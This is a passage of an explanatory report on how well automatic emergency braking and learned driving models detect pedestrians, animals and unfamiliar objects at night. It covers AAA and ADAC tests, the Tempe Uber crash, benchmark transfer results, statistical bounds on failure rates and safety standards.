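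The strips in this test were on black clothing, whereas road workers usually wear them on bright orange or yellow. In the 2025 runs, AAA tested the more realistic combination, a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material. The outfit made almost no difference at night across all four cars, which avoided 13 collisions with it and 12 without it. But the Malibu avoided three collisions instead of one, and the Accord avoided none instead of two. In its five runs with the outfit, the Accord gave no warning and hit the dummy at full speed each time.

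By day, the Accord braked in time for the same outfit in all five runs, so its detector could recognise a person dressed this way. The failure came from the combination of the clothing and the dark, probably because the reflective material shines only when headlights are the main source of light. Testing the car with this clothing by day and with ordinary clothing at night would not have revealed how complete the failure was.

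The German motoring club ADAC found the same weakness in newer cars. *ADAC-Studie* (Hesse, 2026) describes the club's night tests of six models: the Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. All six avoided an adult dummy in an ordinary safety vest, but almost all reacted too late or not at all when the dummy wore standard reflective workwear. All six detected a child dummy in dark clothing, but nearly all failed when it wore reflective clothing and a school bag. Only the Mercedes detected a child dummy in reflective clothing that ran out from behind a parked car.

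ADAC determined a separate reference speed for each car, so the results can't be used to rank the cars. They are still good for comparing the same car's performance under different conditions, and most of the cars went from succeeding to failing when only the clothes changed.

Auto24's *ADAC обнаружила, что современные авто "зависают" от светоотражающей одежды* attributes the problem to reflectors placed low on the body. A safety vest also shines in the headlights, but only on the torso, and it caused no trouble. This suggests that brightness alone did not confuse the cameras. Reflectors on the legs seem more likely to break up the shape that the software looks for. This would fit the Fail2Drive results, in which some detectors appeared to recognise animals by their human-looking legs, although those were different models in a simulator.

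ADAC also suspects that the problem lies in the software that classifies road users rather than in the sensors, so an update could fix many cars already on the road. It still advises pedestrians to wear reflective clothing, because it helps so much with human drivers.

Any carmaker's recordings probably include road workers at night, though perhaps not many, so these pedestrians are not strictly unseen objects. The results show that a system can handle people, darkness and reflective material separately and still fail when they occur together.

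### What official tests require

A car can do well in official night tests without encountering reflective clothing of the kind ADAC used. Hesse notes that the prescribed test scenarios don't yet include it, and the dummies in the standard IIHS test wear black shirts and blue trousers.

Kidd and Spivey warn that standard dummies may encourage carmakers to design their systems too narrowly. Testing organisations specify the dummies in detail so that every sensor registers them as people, and a carmaker can tune its system to that appearance. Some of the improvement since 2019 could come from such tuning. The Accord braked for the standard dummy in some night runs but never for the same dummy in workwear, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

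Regulators and rating bodies differ in how they treat darkness:

| Body | Pedestrian tests in darkness | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 152 | No impact speed limits below 2,000 lux | Cars, pedestrians, bicycles |
| US Standard No. 127 | Yes, with dipped headlights and main beam | Cars, pedestrians |
| Euro NCAP | Yes | Cars, pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists |
| IIHS night rating of 2022 | Yes, below 1 lux | Pedestrians |

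The American standard is the strictest of these in one respect, because it legally requires cars to avoid the dummy altogether at test speeds of up to 65 km/h. Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars star ratings, and IIHS can only reward good performance, but they still have considerable influence. From 2023, IIHS required an advanced or superior night rating for its highest award.

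None of the four includes an animal or a cart in its tests. Carmakers may still train their systems to detect them, and Gastelu (2019) mentions in *AAA test finds some automotive pedestrian detection systems don't work at night* that some systems could already identify large animals. But buyers have no official score to compare, and a carmaker loses no stars if its system fails to respond to animals.

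### The Tempe crash

A person pushing a bicycle is not a standard test target either. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental driving system was controlling the vehicle, a Volvo SUV, with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its report on the crash in 2019.

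The vehicle's sensors detected the woman 5.6 s before the impact, so darkness had not hidden her. At about 70 km/h, the vehicle was then roughly 109 m away and needed about 33 m to stop, by the same formula as before. A system that recognised the danger within the next three seconds could have stopped comfortably.

The perception software classified her as a vehicle, then as "other". It then alternated between the two and later classified her as a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. The system's design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

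The unstable classification became fatal because of how the software predicted motion. Each time the woman's class changed, the system discarded the record of where she had been. It predicted that an object classed as "other" would stay still, and generally that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. She had been walking steadily towards the vehicle's path for several seconds, but the system repeatedly processed her as a new object that would not enter it. A simple rule that ignored the labels and extrapolated her past motion, as Betschinske and Peters's AEB does, would probably have predicted the collision.

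The system recognised the danger only 1.2 s before impact. It did not brake then because Uber had built in a one-second delay, called action suppression, to prevent false braking. During this second, the system was meant to check the hazard while the operator could take over. If it had braked at 8 m/s² as soon as it recognised the danger, with the usual 0.5 s for the brakes to take hold, the vehicle would have hit her at about 45 km/h instead of 63 km/h.

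After that second, if braking within set limits could no longer prevent the collision, the system was designed not to brake as hard as possible, even to make the collision less severe. It sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 s before impact.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, to avoid conflicts between them. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system switched on, varying the woman's movements across 20 runs. The car avoided the collision in 17 runs and slowed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) before impact in the other three. Volvo had an interest in a good result, but the simulation suggests that a conventional AEB of the time could have avoided this pedestrian at night, or at least slowed the car before impact.

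The safety board named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators. The unstable classification was a perception failure, but the system was designed to discard the object's history, delay its response by one second and not brake hard. Better training data might have corrected the classification, but it would not have removed the delay. Uber later removed the delay and changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes.

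### Animals and poor visibility on the road

Most collisions with large animals in the United States involve deer, and these collisions are concentrated around dusk and after dark. The Federal Highway Administration estimated in a 2008 report to Congress that American drivers hit one to two million large animals a year. In 2022, Cunningham and colleagues analysed about a million deer collisions and found them about 14 times as frequent two hours after sunset as two hours before. Deer are more active around dusk, so this figure does not measure the effect of darkness alone. Still, a braking system that recognised deer only by day would not help in many of these collisions.

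Many of these collisions happen on rural roads, at higher speeds than the track tests cover. At 90 km/h, a car needs about 52 m to stop, so with dipped headlights even a system that recognised every deer immediately could often only reduce the impact speed.

Driverless taxis have hit smaller animals, and each case has attracted attention because only the operator has the sensor data. In October 2025, a car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, killed a neighbourhood cat in San Francisco. The company said the cat had darted under the vehicle as it was pulling away. Emergency braking had little bearing on this case. The car needed to detect an animal underneath or right beside it before setting off, and to remember that one had just gone there.

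About a month later, another Waymo car in the city hit a small unleashed dog. Waymo confirmed the collision, but without the sensor recordings outsiders can't tell whether the car failed to detect the dog, misjudged its path or had no room to stop. In an earlier case, in May 2023, a Waymo car killed a dog. The company's initial review found that the system had correctly identified the dog, which ran out from behind a parked vehicle, but could not avoid it. Better recognition would not have saved that dog, but passing the parked vehicle more slowly might have.

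Three incidents are not enough to show how often such cars hit animals, or whether they do so more or less often than human drivers, most of whom never report hitting a cat.

Glare, fog and dust can hide an obstacle as thoroughly as darkness. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began investigating Full Self-Driving, Tesla's mainly camera-based driver assistance system, after four crashes in reduced visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

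The agency set out to examine whether the system can detect poor visibility and respond appropriately. This is a different ability from recognising a pedestrian or a goat in a bad image. A system that detects poor visibility can slow the car before any obstacle appears, as human drivers are supposed to do in fog, so it doesn't need to have been trained on that particular obstacle.

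## What transfer results can establish about safety

After fine-tuning on pedestrians and cars, ReCogDrive braked for many of the camels, cows and sheep that Theodoridis and colleagues placed in its lane. Its braking had generalised beyond the objects it learned to brake for. The paired scenes without an animal show that the animals caused the braking.

Both plans started from the same random noise, so chance cannot explain the difference between them. Cercola and colleagues ran a control replay to rule out chance in their own closed-loop scenes and found no change comparable to the one the inserted vehicle caused.

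These conclusions hold for the scenes the researchers tested. Safety also depends on untested scenes, such as a goat on an unlit road in the rain, and applying the results to those scenes requires further assumptions.

### The case for extrapolating

A goat looks much like a sheep, and both grow in the image as the car approaches. A network that represents these features for one animal probably does so for the other. Theodoridis and colleagues argue that unusual situations require only a few behaviours. If so, a model that has learned to stop for a blocked lane needs no new skill to stop for a goat.

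There is also evidence from image recognition. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that accuracy on familiar test images correlates strongly with accuracy on unfamiliar ones. This held for many kinds of model and for tasks as different as classifying satellite images and wildlife. Where the relationship is a straight line, as *Data Curation Matters* (2025) explains, it can predict how a model will perform in new conditions:

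accuracy in new conditions ≈ a + b × accuracy in familiar conditions

In Fail2Drive, models that score higher on familiar routes also tend to score higher on changed ones. Across its seven learned models, the combined scores on the two kinds of route have a correlation of 0.98. If the same held on real roads, developers could make a model safer in unfamiliar situations by improving its ordinary driving.

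However, finding a and b requires test results from several models in the new conditions, and a line fitted to results in fog may not hold in darkness. Miller and colleagues also found weaker correlations in some cases, including under certain artificial image distortions.

The correlation also concerns averages, which can hide a complete failure. For example, the four best models in Fail2Drive all drove into the wall across the road. For emergency braking, the relationship can even reverse. ReCogDrive's standard driving score rose with each training stage while its reactions to hazards weakened.

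### How much a few trials can show

If a system fails in a share p of cases, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a perfect record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The bound is therefore about 3% after 100 trials and 1% after 300. For very small n, the exact bound is somewhat lower than 3/n. The Toyota Camry avoided a dummy in ordinary clothing in all five of AAA's night runs, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

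Successes in similar conditions are weaker evidence of safety than the same number of independent successes. In the van tests from *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, the neutral world model chose correctly at all 30 moments after the dummy had entered the van's path. If those moments were independent, the failure rate would be below 10% with 95% confidence. But they came from only six trials, and moments from the same trial share the same road, light and dummy. Counting each trial once raises the limit to 39%.

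Comparing two versions of a model is harder still. In Luo and colleagues' van tests, ReCogDrive made four safe passages out of five after open-loop training and one out of five before it. Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce this difference. Five of the ten trials succeeded. If training made no difference, any five of the ten were equally likely to be the successful ones, which gives 252 possibilities. The trained version has at least four successes in 26 of them, and the original version has at least four in another 26:

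p = (26 + 26) ÷ 252 ≈ 0.21

Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. The same proportions would give p ≈ 0.02 with eight successes out of ten against two out of ten.

With a p-value of 0.21, the trials alone are too few to confirm that the training helped, but they don't show that it failed. Luo and colleagues also tested the two versions on images recorded while a rule-based program drove the van. The share of collision-free plans rose from 78.1% to 98.9%, which makes a real improvement more likely.

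### Which cases the researchers chose

More trials reduce random error but don't correct a biased choice of cases. Theodoridis and colleagues' animal test has 291 scenes but only five kinds of animal, so the sample size for predicting whether the model would brake for another kind is closer to five than to 291.

If the model had braked every time for all five similar animals, and the researchers had picked them at random from all kinds that wander onto roads, it could still fail with up to 45% of kinds, at 95% confidence. Under the same assumption, braking every time for all 17 animals that Gerstenecker and colleagues added to CARLA would lower this limit to 16%. But the five similar animals were not a random sample, so success with them would not give a rate for all animals that wander onto roads, which include geese and kangaroos.

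Constructed scenes can also favour hazards that are easy to detect. Theocharous and colleagues tried to create 1,060 dangerous interactions in 53 reconstructed scenes, and found a feasible path for the threatening road user in 979 of them. At distances of 5 to 35 m, these road users remained detectable in more than 95% of unobstructed views. This high detection rate suggests good image quality, but it also means that the scenes include few of the barely visible hazards common at night.

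### A new object in the dark

Researchers usually test darkness and new objects separately. Good results in both tests do not establish that a model will brake for a new object in the dark.

Here is an example with made-up success rates. A model has two ways to recognise an obstacle, and it brakes if either works. One compares the outline with familiar objects. It works for 90% of familiar objects and 10% of new ones, whatever the light. The other uses colour and surface detail. It works 90% of the time by day and 10% at night, whatever the object. If the two fail independently, the model brakes this often:

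| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar object | 99% | 91% |
| New object | 91% | 19% |

For a new object at night, both methods fail in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases.

A researcher who tested only the other three combinations would find that darkness and a new object each lower the success rate by 8 percentage points. Adding the two effects, they would predict a success rate of about 83% for a new object at night, but the true rate is 19%. With a new object at night, the model has neither the surface detail that compensates for an unfamiliar outline by day nor the familiar outline that compensates for missing detail in the dark.

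The Honda Accord in AAA's tests may be a real example. It braked for reflective workwear by day and sometimes for ordinary clothing at night, but never for reflective workwear at night.

*Hidden Hazards* (2026) combines darkness with a partly blocked camera view by covering part of the image in 1,040 real night scenes that have a hazard in the car's path. Covering the hazard raised the collision rate by 4.4 percentage points for AutoVLA and by 9.0 points for another model, Qwen-Drive.

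Qwen-Drive planned to travel a shorter distance when the hazard was covered, which is a sensible precaution. But it shortened its plans by only 0.51 m at night, about half as much as by day, so a daytime test would have overestimated its caution at night. In 186 rain scenes, the change in collisions was not statistically significant, but a sample this small could easily miss a real effect.

*See Less, Drive Better* (2026) describes a test in which a real car drove through a dimly lit underground garage unlike anything in its training and avoided cones and boxes. The test combines poor light with unfamiliar surroundings, but the paper gives no failure rate for it. Steering around a box in a garage is also far easier than making an emergency stop at 80 km/h.

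### "Unseen" objects and unknown pretraining data

The animals in ReCogDrive's test were new only relative to its fine-tuning data. Fail2Drive has the same problem because it allows pretraining on outside data. Gerstenecker and colleagues acknowledge that large models may have encountered similar objects during pretraining, and they consider it impractical to trace such exposure. They tried to limit the problem by including scenarios that are unlikely to appear in real driving datasets.

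How a driving model learned to recognise goats is important for predicting how it will respond to other objects. If it learned from thousands of captioned pictures of goats, its success with them is weak evidence about how it will respond to objects with few such pictures, such as a new type of delivery robot.

Datasets such as nuScenes have been public for years, so pretraining data collected from the web may include some of the test images.

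Researchers could test the model on objects designed after its pretraining data were collected. If the developer publishes those data, researchers could also compare the model's success rate on each object with how often the object appears in the data. A steep fall in the success rate for rarer objects would suggest that the model will do badly with entirely new ones.

### A bound on the error in new conditions

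Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived an upper bound on a model's error in conditions that differ from its training. It applies to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to brake. If S stands for the training conditions (say, day) and T for the new ones (night), the bound for a model h is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

A model's error at night is at most its error by day, plus half the divergence d between day and night images, plus λ, the combined day and night error of the best single model. This bound omits a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the number of images grows.

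The divergence runs from 0 to 2, and researchers can estimate it without labels by training a classifier to tell night images from day images. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. The estimate depends on the type of classifier. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives an example in which a simple classifier cannot separate two sets of data that a more flexible one separates fairly well.

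The last term is the smallest total error that any one model of the chosen type can achieve:

λ = minimum over all h of [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)]

Calculating the night error ε_T requires knowing whether the car should brake in each night image. Unlabelled night recordings therefore cannot be used to calculate λ, however many there are. Anyone with labelled night recordings can measure the model's night error directly, without the bound.

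λ is not always small. If a pedestrian in black doesn't show up in the camera image, no model that relies on that image can brake for them reliably. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) notes that researchers typically assume λ is small, and warns against ignoring it. The training method it examines makes a network's internal representations of different conditions hard to tell apart. This reduces the divergence but also changes λ. For example, a network could make night resemble day by discarding the faint traces of a pedestrian.

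The bound is nearly useless as a guarantee for transfer from day to night. Brightness alone separates most day images from night images, so for a flexible network d is close to 2 and the bound is close to or above 100%. The model may still work well at night, but the theorem cannot show this. Like the bound for Li Auto's network, it also limits only the average error, so it gives little information about how the model will handle a particular obstacle, such as a goat in the road.

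Adding labelled night data to the training helps. Ben-David and colleagues also analyse models that minimise a weighted error:

ε_α(h) = α × ε_T(h) + (1 − α) × ε_S(h)

A weighted error that gives night data weight α differs from the night error by at most (1 − α) × (½ d + λ), so a larger α reduces the effect of the unknown λ. With few night examples, though, a large α also increases the influence of chance.

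### Equal scores but different behaviour

Two models can have the same test score and still behave differently in new conditions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that perform equally well on familiar data.

They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger classifier. The table shows each group's average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

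| Test images | Smaller classifier | Larger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |

The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs. When the contrast changed, accuracy varied between copies of the larger classifier about 20 times as much as it had on ordinary photographs. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the distorted ones. Darkness reduces contrast and increases motion blur, so driving models may well have the same problem, although D'Amour and colleagues did not test any.

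These results are compatible with the strong correlation that Miller and colleagues found. A model with a much higher test score will usually do better in new conditions too, but the score is little help in choosing between models that score about the same. Fail2Drive provides tentative evidence of this. The correlation is 0.98 across all seven learned models but 0.53 among the best four, though four models are too few for a reliable figure.

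In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in retinal images. Two copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for images from the four types of camera in the training data, but their reliability clearly differed for images from a fifth type. A carmaker that retrains its model or changes its camera therefore cannot assume that earlier transfer results still apply. Theodoridis and colleagues report results for one fine-tuned version of ReCogDrive, and another random seed might have produced a larger or smaller improvement with animals.

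### Rare hazards and false braking

Real hazards are so rare that even a very low rate of false braking can outweigh a system's benefits. The following figures are made up to illustrate this.

A car needs to brake in an emergency once every 100,000 km. It also passes ten harmless objects per kilometre that could trigger false braking, such as parked cars, bins and shadows. That makes a million harmless objects for every real hazard. The system brakes for 99% of real hazards and for one in 10,000 harmless objects. Over 100,000 km, this gives

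correct braking: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99

false braking: 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100

About 99% of the system's emergency braking is therefore false, with one false activation every 1,000 km. To match the 100 correct activations per false one that Wang and colleagues reported for Li Auto's fleet, the system could brake for only about one in 100 million harmless objects.

A small test cannot confirm that the false-braking rate is below one in a million. After 1,000 harmless scenes without false braking, the upper bound on the rate is 0.3%, which would still allow 3,000 false activations per real hazard. Confirming the lower rate takes about three million harmless objects without a false activation, or 300,000 km of driving in this example.

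Transfer tests need to check whether a model also brakes when there is no hazard, because a model can avoid unseen objects by braking indiscriminately. Luo and colleagues' model did this when it was trained without harmless control scenes.

### How far a car must drive to show that it is safe

Testing on public roads avoids the bias of hand-picked scenes, but it requires very long distances. Road traffic in the United States causes somewhat more than one death per 100 million miles (160 million km). A system would have to drive about 300 million miles (480 million km) without causing a death to show with 95% confidence that it causes fewer than one per 100 million miles. If it caused one death, the distance would rise to about 470 million miles.

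Li Auto's fleet drove more than a billion kilometres with the learned brake, which is enough to estimate an average accident rate but provides much less evidence about any rare situation. Suppose a car encounters an animal in its path on an unlit road once every ten million kilometres. A billion kilometres would then include 100 such encounters, and even a perfect record would only put an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate. Someone would also have to find all 100 encounters in the data, including those in which the system did not react.

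### Unknown hazards under ISO 21448

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, a field engineers call the safety of the intended functionality. For example, a camera may work as designed and still fail to show a dark animal.

The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers test the known hazardous scenarios, then improve the system or restrict its use, for instance by lowering its top speed at night. They cannot list the unknown ones, so they search for them with long test drives, randomly varied simulations and systematic analysis of conditions that could cause a failure, such as glare. Once they find a hazardous scenario, they handle it in the same way as the known ones.

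Developers must argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low, and they keep looking for new hazards after the cars are on sale. Benchmarks such as Fail2Drive can help them find hazards. But a good score doesn't show that few unknown hazards remain, because the benchmark's designers could include only situations they had thought of.

A statistical method called the Good–Turing estimate gives a rough idea of how much is still unknown:

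probability that the next event is of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once ÷ number of events

If a fleet records 2,000 hazardous events and 40 types occur only once, about 2% of future events should be of a type not yet recorded. This estimate assumes that future driving resembles past driving, so daytime records cannot provide one for night driving.

### Detecting unfamiliar input on the road

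A car could also check its camera images for anything unfamiliar and slow down when it finds something. This could help with hazards that developers didn't foresee.

A more accurate model is not necessarily better at recognising unfamiliar images. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) compares methods of training image classifiers on partly mislabelled data. Several of the classifiers had similar accuracy but differed widely in how well they separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The best methods for images close to the training data were not always the best for very different images.

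*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 56 image models and found that how well detection worked depended strongly on the combination of detection method and training strategy. Developers therefore have to test a detector with the network they will use, and repeat the test when they change the training.

If a model was trained only on daytime driving, its training data contain no night images. A detector that flags images unlike the training data might then raise an alarm on every dark road, with or without a goat on it, and a simple light sensor could do the same. To pick out the goat, the detector needs training data that include ordinary dark roads.

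Another option is to run several copies of a model and slow the car when they disagree. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, two copies of the smaller classifier disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs and on 50.9% of photographs of the same classes of object in unusual settings. But copies can also agree on the wrong answer, and then there would be no warning.

A detector that only reduces the car's speed can be far less precise than one that triggers emergency braking, because a false alarm does less harm. The benefit can still be large, since slowing from 80 to 60 km/h shortens the stopping distance from about 42 m to 26 m.

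*Hidden Hazards* tests a method that tries to repair the model's input and requires no further training. In night scenes with a covered hazard, the paper reports that the method reduced the collision rate from 22.9% to 19.2% for AutoVLA and from 13.9% to 7.0% for Qwen-Drive. It made no significant difference in unaltered night scenes, so it seems to compensate for a blocked view but not for darkness.

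### What a stronger study would report

A stronger study would test familiar and new objects both by day and at night, on the same road and at the same speed. It could then measure whether the two changes are worse together than their separate effects suggest:

interaction = (new object at night − familiar object at night) − (new object by day − familiar object by day)

In the made-up example above, the interaction is (19 − 91) − (91 − 99) = −64 percentage points. If it were close to zero, researchers could reasonably add the separate effects.

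Sixty independent trials in each of the four conditions, all without a failure, would put an upper bound of 5% on the failure rate in each condition. Researchers would draw the new objects at random from a list compiled in advance, for example from crash records. They would keep these objects and all night recordings out of the training data, report results for each kind of object, and disclose what they know about the pretraining data.

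A study would need to pair every hazardous scene with a harmless counterpart and separately measure false braking per kilometre in ordinary driving, by day and at night. The model would control the car in closed loop. The study would also report the speed at impact and the distance at which each obstacle became visible, so that readers could identify collisions that no braking could have prevented.

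The researchers could train five copies of the model to find out how much the results depend on the random seed. Testing each copy sixty times in each of four conditions would take 1,200 trials, plus the harmless counterparts. This would be very expensive on a test track but is manageable in a simulator. Repeating a random selection of the trials on the track would show how well the simulator predicts a real car's behaviour.
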